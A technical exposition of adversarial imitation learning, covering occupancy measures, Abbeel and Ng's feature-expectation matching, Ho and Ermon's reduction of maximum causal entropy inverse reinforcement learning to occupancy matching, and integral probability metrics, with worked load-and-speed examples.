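# Occupancy measure matching in adversarial imitation learning as generalized feature matching

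## Occupancy measures, feature expectations and the linear matching guarantee

Imitation learning means learning to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations, without a reward signal. Adversarial imitation learning methods alternate between training a policy, which chooses actions, and a discriminator, a function that separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Training has succeeded when no available discriminator can separate the two. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the best-known of these methods. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had already proposed the underlying idea, which is to pick some measurable features of behaviour and find a policy whose average on each of them equals the expert's. A discriminator extends that comparison from a few hand-picked features to a large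 class of functions. The case with a few features already shows much of what one can and cannot conclude from a successful match.

### Learning without a reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on nothing earlier than s and a. The first state follows a distribution p₀. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to every state-action pair, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total:

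J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high return when the reward r is known. Often nobody can write r down, and demonstrating the task is easier. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and other factors. Although both could drive competently, they did not believe they could assign weights to these factors.

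Behavioural cloning, the most direct use of demonstrations, fits π(a | s) to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning. The learner's own mistakes change which states it meets, so a small error leads to a state slightly outside the data, where the next error is likely to be larger. Ho and Ermon blame this compounding for the large amounts of data that cloning tends to need, and the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns of arbitrary actions in states that the demonstrations do not cover.

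Inverse reinforcement learning instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as defined in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. Because a reward ranks whole trajectories, single-step errors do not accumulate in the same way. However, the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that many less trivial rewards also fit the same demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result gives a performance guarantee without determining which reward is correct.

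### The occupancy measure

The return of a policy depends on the environment, the policy and the passage of time all at once. The occupancy measure folds these into one table of numbers, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π).

If every run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then ρ_π(s, a) is the probability that the run's last state-action pair is (s, a). The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of ρ_π sum to 1. Many papers, including *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (Kim and Park, 2018), omit this factor, so their occupancy measures sum to 1/(1 − γ).

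The expected reward at step t is the sum over pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a). Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up over t gives

J(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) = ⟨ρ_π, r⟩ / (1 − γ).

The occupancy measure ρ turns an expectation over whole trajectories into an expectation under a single distribution over state-action pairs, which is why *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a key object for imitation. Two policies with the same ρ have the same return under every reward function. If two policies' occupancy measures differ at some state-action pair, a reward of 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere gives them different returns.

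Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy, since an agent cannot spend time in a state without getting there. The valid ones satisfy one equation per state:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

The first term on the right counts runs that start in s. The second comes from all later steps. To be in s at step t, a run must have been at some pair (s′, a′) at step t − 1 and moved from there to s, and the shift by one step gives a factor of γ. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel modelling, compare these equations to the conservation of traffic on a road network. The mass at a state is the mass that enters from outside plus the discounted mass that arrives from its predecessors.

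The converse also holds. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any non-negative table satisfying the flow equations is the occupancy measure of the policy

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′).

Their proof fixes this policy and rewrites the flow equations as a square linear system for ρ. Because γ is below 1, the system's matrix is strictly diagonally dominant and therefore invertible, so ρ must be the policy's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon cite the result as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which needs a small qualification. In a state the policy never reaches, the quotient defining the policy is 0/0, and changing the choice of action there does not change ρ. Equal occupancy measures therefore imply equal behaviour only in the states that the policies visit.

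### Matching averages when the reward is linear

Let φ(s, a) be a vector of k features, each between 0 and 1. In the driving case one feature might equal 1 when the car is in the right lane, another when it is touching another car. The feature expectation of a policy is the average of φ under its occupancy measure:

μ_π = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) φ(s, a).

Suppose now that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, with w unknown. Substituting into the formula for the return gives J(π) = w·μ_π / (1 − γ). The environment, however complicated, affects the return only through k numbers. Write π_E for the expert's policy and μ_E for its feature expectation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

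|J(π) − J(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_π − μ_E‖ / (1 − γ).

This is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. They use discounted sums instead of the averages in the formula above, so their distance already includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), and their bound is ‖w‖ times that distance. When γ = 0.99, the factor is 100, so a distance of 0.001 between averages allows a return gap of 0.1 when ‖w‖ = 1, on a scale where returns can reach 100.

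The bound depends on the weights w only through their length. A policy that matches μ_E performs as well as the expert under every w, including the true one, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true w. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either. The bound only limits how far the learner's performance can differ from the expert's, so if the expert drives badly under w, a learner that matches μ_E will drive equally badly.

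The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in features the designer already knows. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) describes this assumption as common and cites the 2004 paper. If the reward is only approximately linear, so that r = w·φ + e with |e| ≤ δ, a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly can differ from the expert in return by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), because the absolute differences between two occupancy measures sum to at most 2. Abbeel and Ng state the same bound up to a constant. How useful the bound is depends on δ, which nobody can measure without knowing r.

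### The algorithm, and why it returns a mixture

To find a policy with the right averages, Abbeel and Ng first estimate μ_E from the expert's trajectories. They start from an arbitrary policy, compute its feature expectation, and then repeat a loop:

1. Find the weight vector v, of length at most 1, for which the expert's score v·μ_E exceeds the score of every policy found so far by the largest margin.
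2. Stop if that margin is at most a tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning with v·φ as the reward, add the resulting optimal policy to the collection, and compute its feature expectation.

The first step amounts to training a linear classifier, since a support vector machine that labels the expert's feature expectation +1 and all the others −1 finds the same v. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole procedure as having one part that produces a classifier to distinguish the expert from every strategy so far, and another that searches for a strategy the classifier classifies as the expert's. This closely resembles alternating between a discriminator and a policy, except that the classifier here is linear in k given features. Abbeel and Ng stress that v need not be the expert's real reward, and their guarantee does not assume that it is.

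The loop takes on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds, with ε in the paper's unnormalized units. To get a return within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is now a failure probability), 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrated trajectories are enough. Neither expression depends on the number of states. The bound on trajectories is very conservative. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns of up to 10 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 19,000 trajectories, while the driving experiments in the same paper used one trajectory per driving style.

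The loop produces a collection of policies, and possibly none of them matches the expert. Each policy from the third step is optimal for some linear reward, so its feature expectation lies on the boundary of the achievable set, while the expert's may lie well inside. When the loop stops, for every vector of reward weights of length at most 1, some policy in the collection does at least as well as the expert, up to ε, but which policy does so depends on the weights. A person can look at the candidates and choose one. Alternatively, a quadratic program can find the weighted average of the collection's feature expectations that is closest to μ_E, and the learner can use the averaging weights λᵢ as probabilities. At the start of each trajectory, the learner draws policy i with probability λᵢ and follows it to the end. The feature expectation of this mixture is exactly Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ, and at most k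 + 1 policies need a positive weight. The learner cannot redraw the policy at every step, because switching between policies within a trajectory would change the proportions in which it visits states.

Syed and colleagues showed how to turn such a mixture into a single stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. They averaged the occupancy measures of the component policies with weights λᵢ. The flow equations are linear, so the average satisfies them, and the quotient formula gives a policy with that occupancy measure. This differs from averaging the action probabilities, because a component that seldom visits a state has little effect on the action probabilities there. They also noticed that when the return and the constraints are linear in ρ, a single linear program can solve the whole problem. On a 48-by-48 gridworld with 2,304 features, this took 11 seconds. Three versions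 of the earlier iterative algorithm, which Syed and Schapire introduced in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds.

In practice, the original method did well with features that suited the task. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a 128-by-128 gridworld whose reward depended only on which of 64 regions the agent was in, with one feature per region. The learner came close to the expert after a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere needed far more. In a driving simulator, one of the two authors demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately dangerous, for two minutes each. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the results by and picked the learned policies by inspection, but they judged that the method had captured every style. The feature averages mostly support this.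 For the "nasty" driver, who hits as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 for the learner. Their lane use matched less closely, with the demonstrator spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%.

The 15 driving features consist of five indicators for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. No feature combines position with distance, so even matching all 15 averages exactly would not determine which lane the collisions happen in.

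### The load-and-speed example

A problem with a single step shows how much room such a gap can leave. A robot carries one load per episode. The load is heavy or light with probability 1/2 each, the robot observes which, and it goes slow or fast. The expert goes slow with a heavy load and fast with a light one. Let x be the probability that a policy goes fast when the load is heavy, and y the probability that it goes fast when the load is light. The expert has x = 0 and y = 1. With only one step γ is 0, and the occupancy measure is the probability of each combination:

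| | slow | fast |
|---|---|---|
| heavy | (1 − x)/2 | x/2 |
| light | (1 − y)/2 | y/2 |

The flow equations require each row to sum to 1/2, which leaves two free numbers, x and y.

If the only feature equals 1 when the robot goes fast and 0 when it goes slow, its expectation is (x + y)/2, which is 1/2 for the expert. A policy therefore matches the expert's feature expectation whenever x + y = 1. The policy with x = 1 and y = 0 matches it exactly, even though it goes fast with every heavy load and slow with every light one, the opposite of what the expert does in every episode. The expert never carries a heavy load fast, but a matching policy does so in a share x/2 of episodes, which can be as high as half.

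The algorithm does not avoid the problem. If it starts from the policy that always goes slow, the initial feature expectation is 0. The weight that favours the expert is then v = 1, and the optimal policy for that reward always goes fast, with feature expectation 1. No weight now ranks the expert's 1/2 above both 0 and 1, so the loop stops, and the quadratic program gives each policy probability 1/2. The learner therefore picks one of the two policies at random before each episode, regardless of the load, and carries a heavy load fast in one episode out of four.

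This is consistent with the guarantee, since all the matching policies earn the same as the expert under any reward of the form w times "fast". Suppose instead that the true reward is 1 for the expert's choice of speed and 0 for the other. A matching policy then earns 1 − x, which ranges from the expert's 1 down to 0. The bound for rewards outside the span of the features allows this full range. The nearest available approximation to the reward is the constant 1/2 (constants match automatically because ρ always sums to 1), so δ = 1/2 and the permitted gap is 2δ = 1.

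Whether this matters depends on the aim. Syed and colleagues accept that the apprentice's policy can be "very different" from the expert's, because they want performance under a reward from a known family, not resemblance. Such performance is not enough for someone who wants the robot to behave like the expert, or who doubts that the list of features is complete. More generally, Ho and Ermon point out that doing as well as the expert on a whole family of cost functions does not give the learner the expert's policy unless the family contains the expert's true cost function (the reward with its sign reversed).

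A policy over |S| states and |A| actions has |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, but matching k feature averages imposes at most k equations on its occupancy measure. With one indicator feature for every state-action pair, the feature expectation is the occupancy measure itself, and a match forces the learner to act as the expert does in every state the expert visits. In a large environment, however, no realistic set of demonstrations would be enough to estimate all of these expectations. It remains to determine which functions, between a single feature and one for every pair, a learner must compare for a match to imply imitation.

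## How inverse reinforcement learning turns into occupancy matching

Ho and Ermon worked out which policy inverse reinforcement learning produces when a learner infers a cost function and then trains on it. This policy can be described without the inferred cost, as the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, with a bonus for acting randomly. The designer chooses a penalty on cost functions, which determines how closeness is measured. One penalty leads to matching a few feature averages, and another leads to matching the entire occupancy measure.

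### Inferring a cost with an entropy bonus

The derivation uses costs, c = −r, so lower is better. It also needs a measure of how random a policy is. The causal entropy of π is

H(π) = −Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) log π(a | s),

the randomness of the action choice, averaged over the states that the policy visits. It is 0 for a deterministic policy and log |A| for one that picks uniformly among |A| actions everywhere. (Ho and Ermon's unnormalized entropy and expected costs are both larger by the factor 1/(1 − γ). Removing the factor only rescales the penalty ψ introduced below.)

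Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus solves

RL(c) = argmin_π −H(π) + ⟨ρ_π, c⟩.

Gleave and Toyer derive the solution, which looks like ordinary dynamic programming with a softened maximum over actions:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),
Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Lowering an action's Q-value by 1 makes the action about 2.7 times less likely relative to the others, but no finite cost brings its probability to zero.

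Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to cost:

IRL_ψ(π_E) = argmax_c −ψ(c) + min_π [−H(π) + ⟨ρ_π, c⟩] − ⟨ρ_E, c⟩.

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, c ranges over all functions of state and action, and ψ is a convex penalty, which may equal +∞ for costs the designer wants to exclude. Apart from the penalty, the objective is the lowest total any policy can reach, including the entropy bonus, minus the expert's cost. It is high when the expert has a low cost under c and other policies have high costs.

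The entropy term removes the trivial solution, a cost of zero everywhere. Without it, and with ψ = 0, the objective cannot exceed 0, because the minimum runs over the expert's own policy too, and c = 0 already reaches 0. With the entropy term, c = 0 has a single optimal policy, the uniformly random one, so it explains only an expert who acts at random. Gleave and Toyer also give the objective a statistical reading. When ψ = 0 it equals

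Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s, a) log π_c(a | s), with π_c = RL(c),

the average log-probability of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for c. Maximizing it gives a maximum likelihood estimate, under a model in which the expert makes random mistakes and makes costly ones less often.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues maximized the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories, and in 2010 they corrected this method by using causal entropy instead. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two methods coincide in deterministic environments. When transitions are random, trajectory entropy also counts their randomness, and Gleave and Toyer show that this can favour risky actions. Suppose one action always returns 0, while another returns 2 or −10 with equal probability. The 2008 formula, extended to this case, weights each trajectory by its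 probability times the exponential of its return. The gamble then has weight (e² + e⁻¹⁰)/2 ≈ 3.7 against 1 for the safe action, so the model picks it 79% of the time. Under causal entropy, the gamble's Q is its mean return of −4, and the policy picks it 1.8% of the time.

### Changing variables from policies to occupancy measures

The minimization over π is awkward as it stands. Action probabilities at early steps multiply those at later steps, so the expected cost is not a convex function of the policy. Ho and Ermon therefore rewrite everything in terms of ρ. Because of the one-to-one correspondence that Syed and colleagues proved (up to choices in unvisited states), minimizing over policies is the same as minimizing over the set D of valid occupancy measures. Linear equations and non-negativity define D, so it is convex and closed, and it is bounded because the entries sum to 1. The expected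 cost ⟨ρ, c⟩ is linear in ρ, and the entropy becomes

H̄(ρ) = −Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) log( ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′) ).

This function is strictly concave on D, meaning that the entropy of the average of two different occupancy measures is greater than the average of their entropies. In the load-and-speed problem, for instance, the policies "always slow" and "always fast" both have entropy 0. The average of their occupancy measures has 1/4 in every cell of the table, and its entropy is log 2.

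To prove strict concavity, take ρ and ρ′ in D and a weight λ strictly between 0 and 1. Applying the log-sum inequality to each state-action pair gives

H̄(λρ + (1 − λ)ρ′) ≥ λH̄(ρ) + (1 − λ)H̄(ρ′),

with equality only if the two policies agree in every state that both visit. But then ρ = ρ′. Both policies start from p₀ and agree in the starting states, so they reach the same next states with the same probabilities, agree there too, and so on. This last step relies on the flow equations. For arbitrary non-negative tables H̄ is not strictly concave, since doubling a table simply doubles its H̄.

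### The saddle-point argument

Now collect the terms into one function:

L(ρ, c) = −H̄(ρ) − ψ(c) + ⟨ρ − ρ_E, c⟩.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes the minimum of L over ρ and then looks for the c that makes this minimum largest. Suppose one does it in the other order. For a fixed ρ, the largest value over c of the terms that involve c is

sup_c ⟨ρ − ρ_E, c⟩ − ψ(c) = ψ*(ρ − ρ_E),

which is the definition of the convex conjugate ψ*. It is the learner's excess cost over the expert under the least favourable cost function, after subtracting the penalty on that function. Ho and Ermon's central proposition states that both orders lead to the same policy:

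RL(IRL_ψ(π_E)) = argmin_π −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

The proof takes three steps.

1. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and D is convex and compact. A standard minimax theorem then gives min_ρ sup_c L = sup_c min_ρ L.
2. Let ρ_A attain the minimum on the left, and let c̃ attain the supremum on the right, so that c̃ is a solution of the inverse problem. Then L(ρ_A, c̃) ≤ sup_c L(ρ_A, c) = min_ρ L(ρ, c̃) ≤ L(ρ_A, c̃). The two ends are the same number, so every inequality is an equality, and ρ_A minimizes L(·, c̃). The pair (ρ_A, c̃) is a saddle point.
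3. Training on c̃ also minimizes L(·, c̃), because the terms ψ(c̃) and ⟨ρ_E, c̃⟩ do not depend on ρ. Since L(·, c̃) is strictly convex, it has only one minimizer. The trained policy therefore has occupancy measure ρ_A.

The last step fails without the entropy term. For example, if ψ = 0, then c̃ = 0 solves the inverse problem and every policy is optimal for it, but only ρ_E minimizes ψ*(ρ − ρ_E). A policy with occupancy measure ρ_E is among the optimal policies for c̃, but the learner may choose a different one.

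### Working out three penalties

Let φ again be a vector of features, let μ_π and μ_E be the feature expectations of the learner and the expert, and let w be a vector of weights, this time on costs.

| Penalty ψ(c) | ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) | Problem for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every c | 0 if ρ_π = ρ_E, otherwise +∞ | Reproduce ρ_E exactly |
| 0 if c = w·φ for some w, otherwise +∞ | 0 if μ_π = μ_E, otherwise +∞ | Find the most random policy with the expert's feature expectations |
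| 0 if c = w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ α, otherwise +∞ | α‖μ_π − μ_E‖ | Trade the feature gap against entropy |

A constant ψ penalizes all cost functions equally. If ρ_π and ρ_E differ anywhere, using a large multiple of their difference as the cost makes ⟨ρ_π − ρ_E, c⟩ arbitrarily large. The learner must therefore maximize entropy subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state-action pair, which only ρ_E satisfies. L is the Lagrangian of this problem, and the costs c(s, a) are its Lagrange multipliers, one for each pair. Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of an occupancy matching problem, and that the recovered cost function is the dual optimum.

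If the expert gives every action a positive probability, c(s, a) = −log π_E(a | s) is a suitable set of multipliers. With this cost, −H(π) + ⟨ρ_π, c⟩ is the average of log(π(a | s)/π_E(a | s)) under ρ_π. This is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only if π agrees with the expert in the states π visits. Every policy with positive action probabilities is soft-optimal for some cost of this form, so maximizing the likelihood over all costs is the same as maximizing it over all such policies, which is behavioural cloning with a logarithmic loss. With full knowledge of ρ_E and no restriction on costs, learning a cost function therefore has no advantage over behavioural cloning. Any advantage has to come from interaction with the environment when data are limited, or from the choice of ψ.

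Next, allow only weighted sums of k features, with no limit on the weights. The difference in expected cost is now w·(μ_π − μ_E), which some w makes arbitrarily large unless the feature expectations agree. The learner solves

maximize H(π) subject to μ_π = μ_E,

with k constraints and k multipliers. This is feature matching as a hard constraint, the form in which Ziebart and colleagues posed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Gleave and Toyer describe the usual algorithm, dual ascent. It solves the soft dynamic programming equations for the current w, computes μ_π, and moves w a small step in the direction μ_π − μ_E, which raises the cost of any feature that the learner shows more often than the expert. Every step requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. This expense is Ho and Ermon's reason for working on the policy side of the equation instead.

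Abbeel and Ng's loop returned whichever matching mixture of policies it happened to produce. Maximizing entropy selects exactly one occupancy measure, but not the expert's. In the load-and-speed problem, with "fast" as the only feature, matching requires x + y = 1, where x and y are the probabilities of going fast with a heavy and with a light load. The entropy of the policy is (h(x) + h(y))/2, where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Every matching policy has y = 1 − x, and h(1 − x) = h(x), so its entropy is h(x), which is largest at x = y = 1/2. The learner therefore goes fast with probability 1/2 whatever the load, which gives it the same occupancy measure as the mixture that the earlier algorithm returned. The multiplier is w = 0, so the inferred cost is the same as for an expert who acts at random.

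Gleave and Toyer mention a principled defence of this choice. Among the distributions consistent with the data, the one with the highest entropy minimizes the worst-case expected log loss. In the example, predicting 1/2 gives an expected loss of log 2 per episode against every expert with x + y = 1, and any other prediction does worse against at least one of them. The coin toss is therefore a cautious forecast for someone who knows only the average frequency of going fast, but it is not evidence that the expert tosses a coin.

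Bounding the weights by ‖w‖ ≤ α turns the hard constraint into a penalty. The least favourable w has length α and points in the direction of μ_π − μ_E, so the learner minimizes −H(π) + α‖μ_π − μ_E‖. As α grows, the entropy term matters less, and Ho and Ermon recover the original apprenticeship objective in the limit. The penalty can enforce an exact match at a finite α because it uses the norm and not its square. Suppose the expert in the load problem went fast in three episodes out of four. A learner with x = y = 3/4 is soft-optimal when going fast has cost −log 3, about −1.1. If α is at least 1.1, the learner matches the 75% exactly, but with α = 0.5 it goes fast only 62% of the time.

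Other penalties can allow costs outside a linear family. GAIL uses one for which ψ* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant.

### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues retrace the derivation in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) and note that the equivalence holds "under certain assumptions". Three of these assumptions deserve closer examination.

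Ho and Ermon assume finite state and action spaces to avoid technical conditions on sets of functions, although their algorithm runs in continuous environments. With continuous actions, densities replace probabilities and the entropy of a deterministic policy is −∞, so even stating the problem for a deterministic expert takes more care. In their experiments, Ho and Ermon also set the weight on entropy to zero for every task except an arm-reaching one. A zero weight removes the strict convexity that the proof used, so for those runs the proposition is a guide to designing the objective and does not describe exactly what the algorithm computes.

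The penalty ψ has to be convex in the table of costs but, as Ho and Ermon point out, need not be convex in the parameters of a network that represents the costs. A penalty that only excludes costs outside some class is convex only if the class is convex, and the set of functions that a fixed network can represent usually is not. The two sides of the proposition can then disagree. Suppose that the load problem allows just two costs, +1 for going fast and −1 for going fast. Minimizing −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) gives x = y = 1/2, because one of the two costs penalizes any departure from the expert's average of 1/2. The inverse problem has to pick one of the costs, and a policy trained on it goes fast either 27% or 73% of the time. Adding all the costs in between makes c = 0 available and restores the agreement. A class and its convex hull have the same ψ*, so the policy-side problem has the same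 solution for both, even when inverse reinforcement learning over the original class leads to a different policy.

The proof also assumes that some cost c̃ attains the maximum, which may not be true. With constant ψ, c = −log π_E attains it when all the expert's action probabilities are positive. If the expert is deterministic and has more than one action available, this formula assigns an infinite cost to the actions the expert never takes. No finite cost can replace it, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability.

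The load-and-speed expert shows the problem because it is deterministic. Let the cost be B for the wrong speed and 0 for the right one. The soft-optimal policy then chooses the wrong speed with probability 1/(1 + e^B), and the objective of the inverse problem is −log(1 + e^(−B)). Raising B always improves the objective, which approaches 0 without reaching it. An error rate of 1% requires B ≈ 4.6, and one of 0.1% requires B ≈ 6.9. Ho and Ermon's corollary, that training on the inferred cost reproduces ρ_E when ψ is constant, holds only vacuously here, since no optimal cost exists to train on.

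The corollary still holds in the limit. The objective falls short of its supremum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the learner's action probabilities from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. So if a sequence of costs brings the objective to its supremum, the learner's policy converges to the expert's. Restricting the weights to a norm ball guarantees a maximum, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has one, but the learner then keeps making some mistakes, however many features it has.

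A recent extension from linear to kernel rewards has the same limitation. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others, and it uses long-run average rewards instead of discounted ones. It first takes the reward to be linear in finitely many features, then lets it range over a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a similarity measure k(z, z′) between inputs. The feature vector of an input z becomes the function k(·, z), and the linear model is a special case. The paper proves that any stationary point of the expected log-likelihood yields a policy of maximum causal entropy that matches the expert's feature expectations, but it assumes that one exists.

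In the kernel experiment by Alkır and colleagues, consumers decide whether to stay with one of two service providers or switch. There are four states, two actions and a deterministic expert. The Gaussian kernel distinguishes all eight state-action pairs, so matching the kernel features means matching the whole occupancy measure, which no soft-optimal policy with finite parameters can do here. After 80,000 gradient steps, the log-likelihood was −0.0197, where a perfect match would give 0. The largest error in an action probability was 0.065, in the state where the expert population spends only 5% of its time. Alkır and colleagues reasonably describe the recovered policy as close to the expert's. Stopping after finitely many steps would leave some error in any case, but in this example no finite optimum exists, however long the run.

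### Why not match the demonstrations exactly?

In practice the learner has a sample of trajectories instead of ρ_E. Let ρ̂_E be the discounted state-action frequencies in that sample. With a constant ψ, the learner must then match these frequencies exactly, so that ρ_π = ρ̂_E, which Ho and Ermon reject for large environments. Most state-action pairs never occur in the sample, and exact matching would prevent the learner from ever visiting them, only because data is lacking. Suppose the expert goes slow with a light load one time in fifty. In a sample of 20 light loads, there is a two-in-three chance that the expert never does this, and the learner could then never go slow with a light load either.

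Often no policy can match the sample, because the frequencies in ρ̂_E also reflect chance events in the environment. Suppose the load problem has three demonstrations, two with heavy loads and one with a light load. Then ρ̂_E puts 2/3 of its mass on heavy loads, but every policy's occupancy measure puts 1/2 there. The inverse problem has no solution either, because a cost of −t for heavy loads and +t for light ones, at either speed, raises the objective by t/3, and t can be arbitrarily large. For the same reason, no policy can satisfy feature matching as a hard constraint if one of the features indicates a heavy load.

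Exact matching also takes a lot of computation because it imposes one constraint for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon note that this defeats the purpose of describing the policy with a limited number of parameters.

A penalty that stays finite when the two occupancy measures differ avoids the infeasibility. With ‖w‖ ≤ α, the unavoidable gap in the frequency of heavy loads adds a bounded amount to the objective, and the learner can still reduce the other gaps. However, the expert's behaviour influences the trained policy only through the inferred cost, so the learner loses whatever the allowed costs cannot express. Bhattacharyya and colleagues see this as part of the reason why apprenticeship methods with a few fixed features can imitate badly. A useful ψ has to allow costs that capture how the expert's actions depend on the state, without letting the learner exploit every chance pattern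 in the sample.

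## How the class of cost functions fixes the statistics that are matched

The simplest penalties ψ are 0 for every cost function in some class C and +∞ for all others. With such a penalty, ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) is the largest amount by which the learner's average cost exceeds the expert's, over all cost functions in C. Designing the penalty then means choosing C, which determines which averages must agree after a successful match.

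The corresponding distance is an integral probability metric (IPM), the largest difference in expectation between two distributions over a class of test functions:

d_C(ρ_π, ρ_E) = sup_{c ∈ C} |⟨ρ_π − ρ_E, c⟩|.

Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, trace the name to a 1997 paper by Müller. If C contains −c whenever it contains c, the absolute value is redundant and d_C equals ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe a large family of imitation methods in these terms. They call the expectation of each function in the class a moment, and note that if the class contains the true reward, a learner that matches every moment performs as well as the expert.

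Despite its name, an integral probability metric (IPM) can be zero for two different distributions. How closely the distributions must agree when the IPM is zero depends on the cost class C and, in imitation learning, on the environment.

### What a distance of zero implies

Let Δ = ρ_π − ρ_E, and let C be closed under negation. If the supremum of ⟨Δ, c⟩ over C is zero, then ⟨Δ, c⟩ ≤ 0 for every c in C. Since −c is also in C, ⟨Δ, −c⟩ ≤ 0 as well, so ⟨Δ, c⟩ = 0. Conversely, if ⟨Δ, c⟩ is zero for every c in C, the supremum is zero. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the learner and the expert have the same average on every function in C.

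Equality on C carries over to many functions outside C. If g = w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ with any weights, then ⟨Δ, g⟩ = Σᵢ wᵢ⟨Δ, cᵢ⟩ = 0. It carries over to limits as well. Suppose that for every ε > 0 there is such a combination g_ε that differs from g by at most ε at every state-action pair. Then

|⟨Δ, g⟩| ≤ |⟨Δ, g_ε⟩| + |⟨Δ, g − g_ε⟩| ≤ 0 + 2ε,

because the absolute values of the entries of Δ sum to at most 2. Since ε can be as small as one likes, ⟨Δ, g⟩ = 0. A match on C is thus a match on the linear span of C, meaning all weighted sums of its members, and on everything that the span can approximate uniformly. In a finite environment the limits add nothing, because the span already contains them.

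The span of C can be far larger than C itself. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studies this for generative adversarial networks, in which a network that produces data trains against a discriminator. It proves that two distributions with d_C = 0 must be equal whenever the span of C, together with the constants, can approximate every bounded continuous function. On a compact space the condition is also necessary. Discriminators with a single neuron compute σ(v·z + b) from an input z, where σ is a fixed function and v and b are adjustable. On a compact set, they satisfy the condition if σ is continuous and not a polynomial and v and b are unrestricted, because their weighted sums are networks with one hidden layer, which can then approximate any continuous function. No single discriminator has to be good at telling the two distributions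 apart. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a general sufficient condition for broader classes, which may contain unbounded functions.

### Averages that no policy can change

Imitation needs less than this, because the learner and the expert act in the same environment. Both occupancy measures satisfy the flow equations, so subtracting one set from the other gives, for every state s,

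Σₐ Δ(s, a) = γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) Δ(s′, a′).

Multiply each equation by a number Φ(s) and add them up. The result is ⟨Δ, u⟩ = 0 for the function

u(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′).

Along a trajectory, the discounted sum of u = Φ(sₜ) − γΦ(sₜ₊₁) telescopes to Φ(s₀), and the policy has no influence on the first state. Every policy therefore has the same average of u, so the learner and expert match on it before any training. Adding such a u to a reward is called potential shaping.

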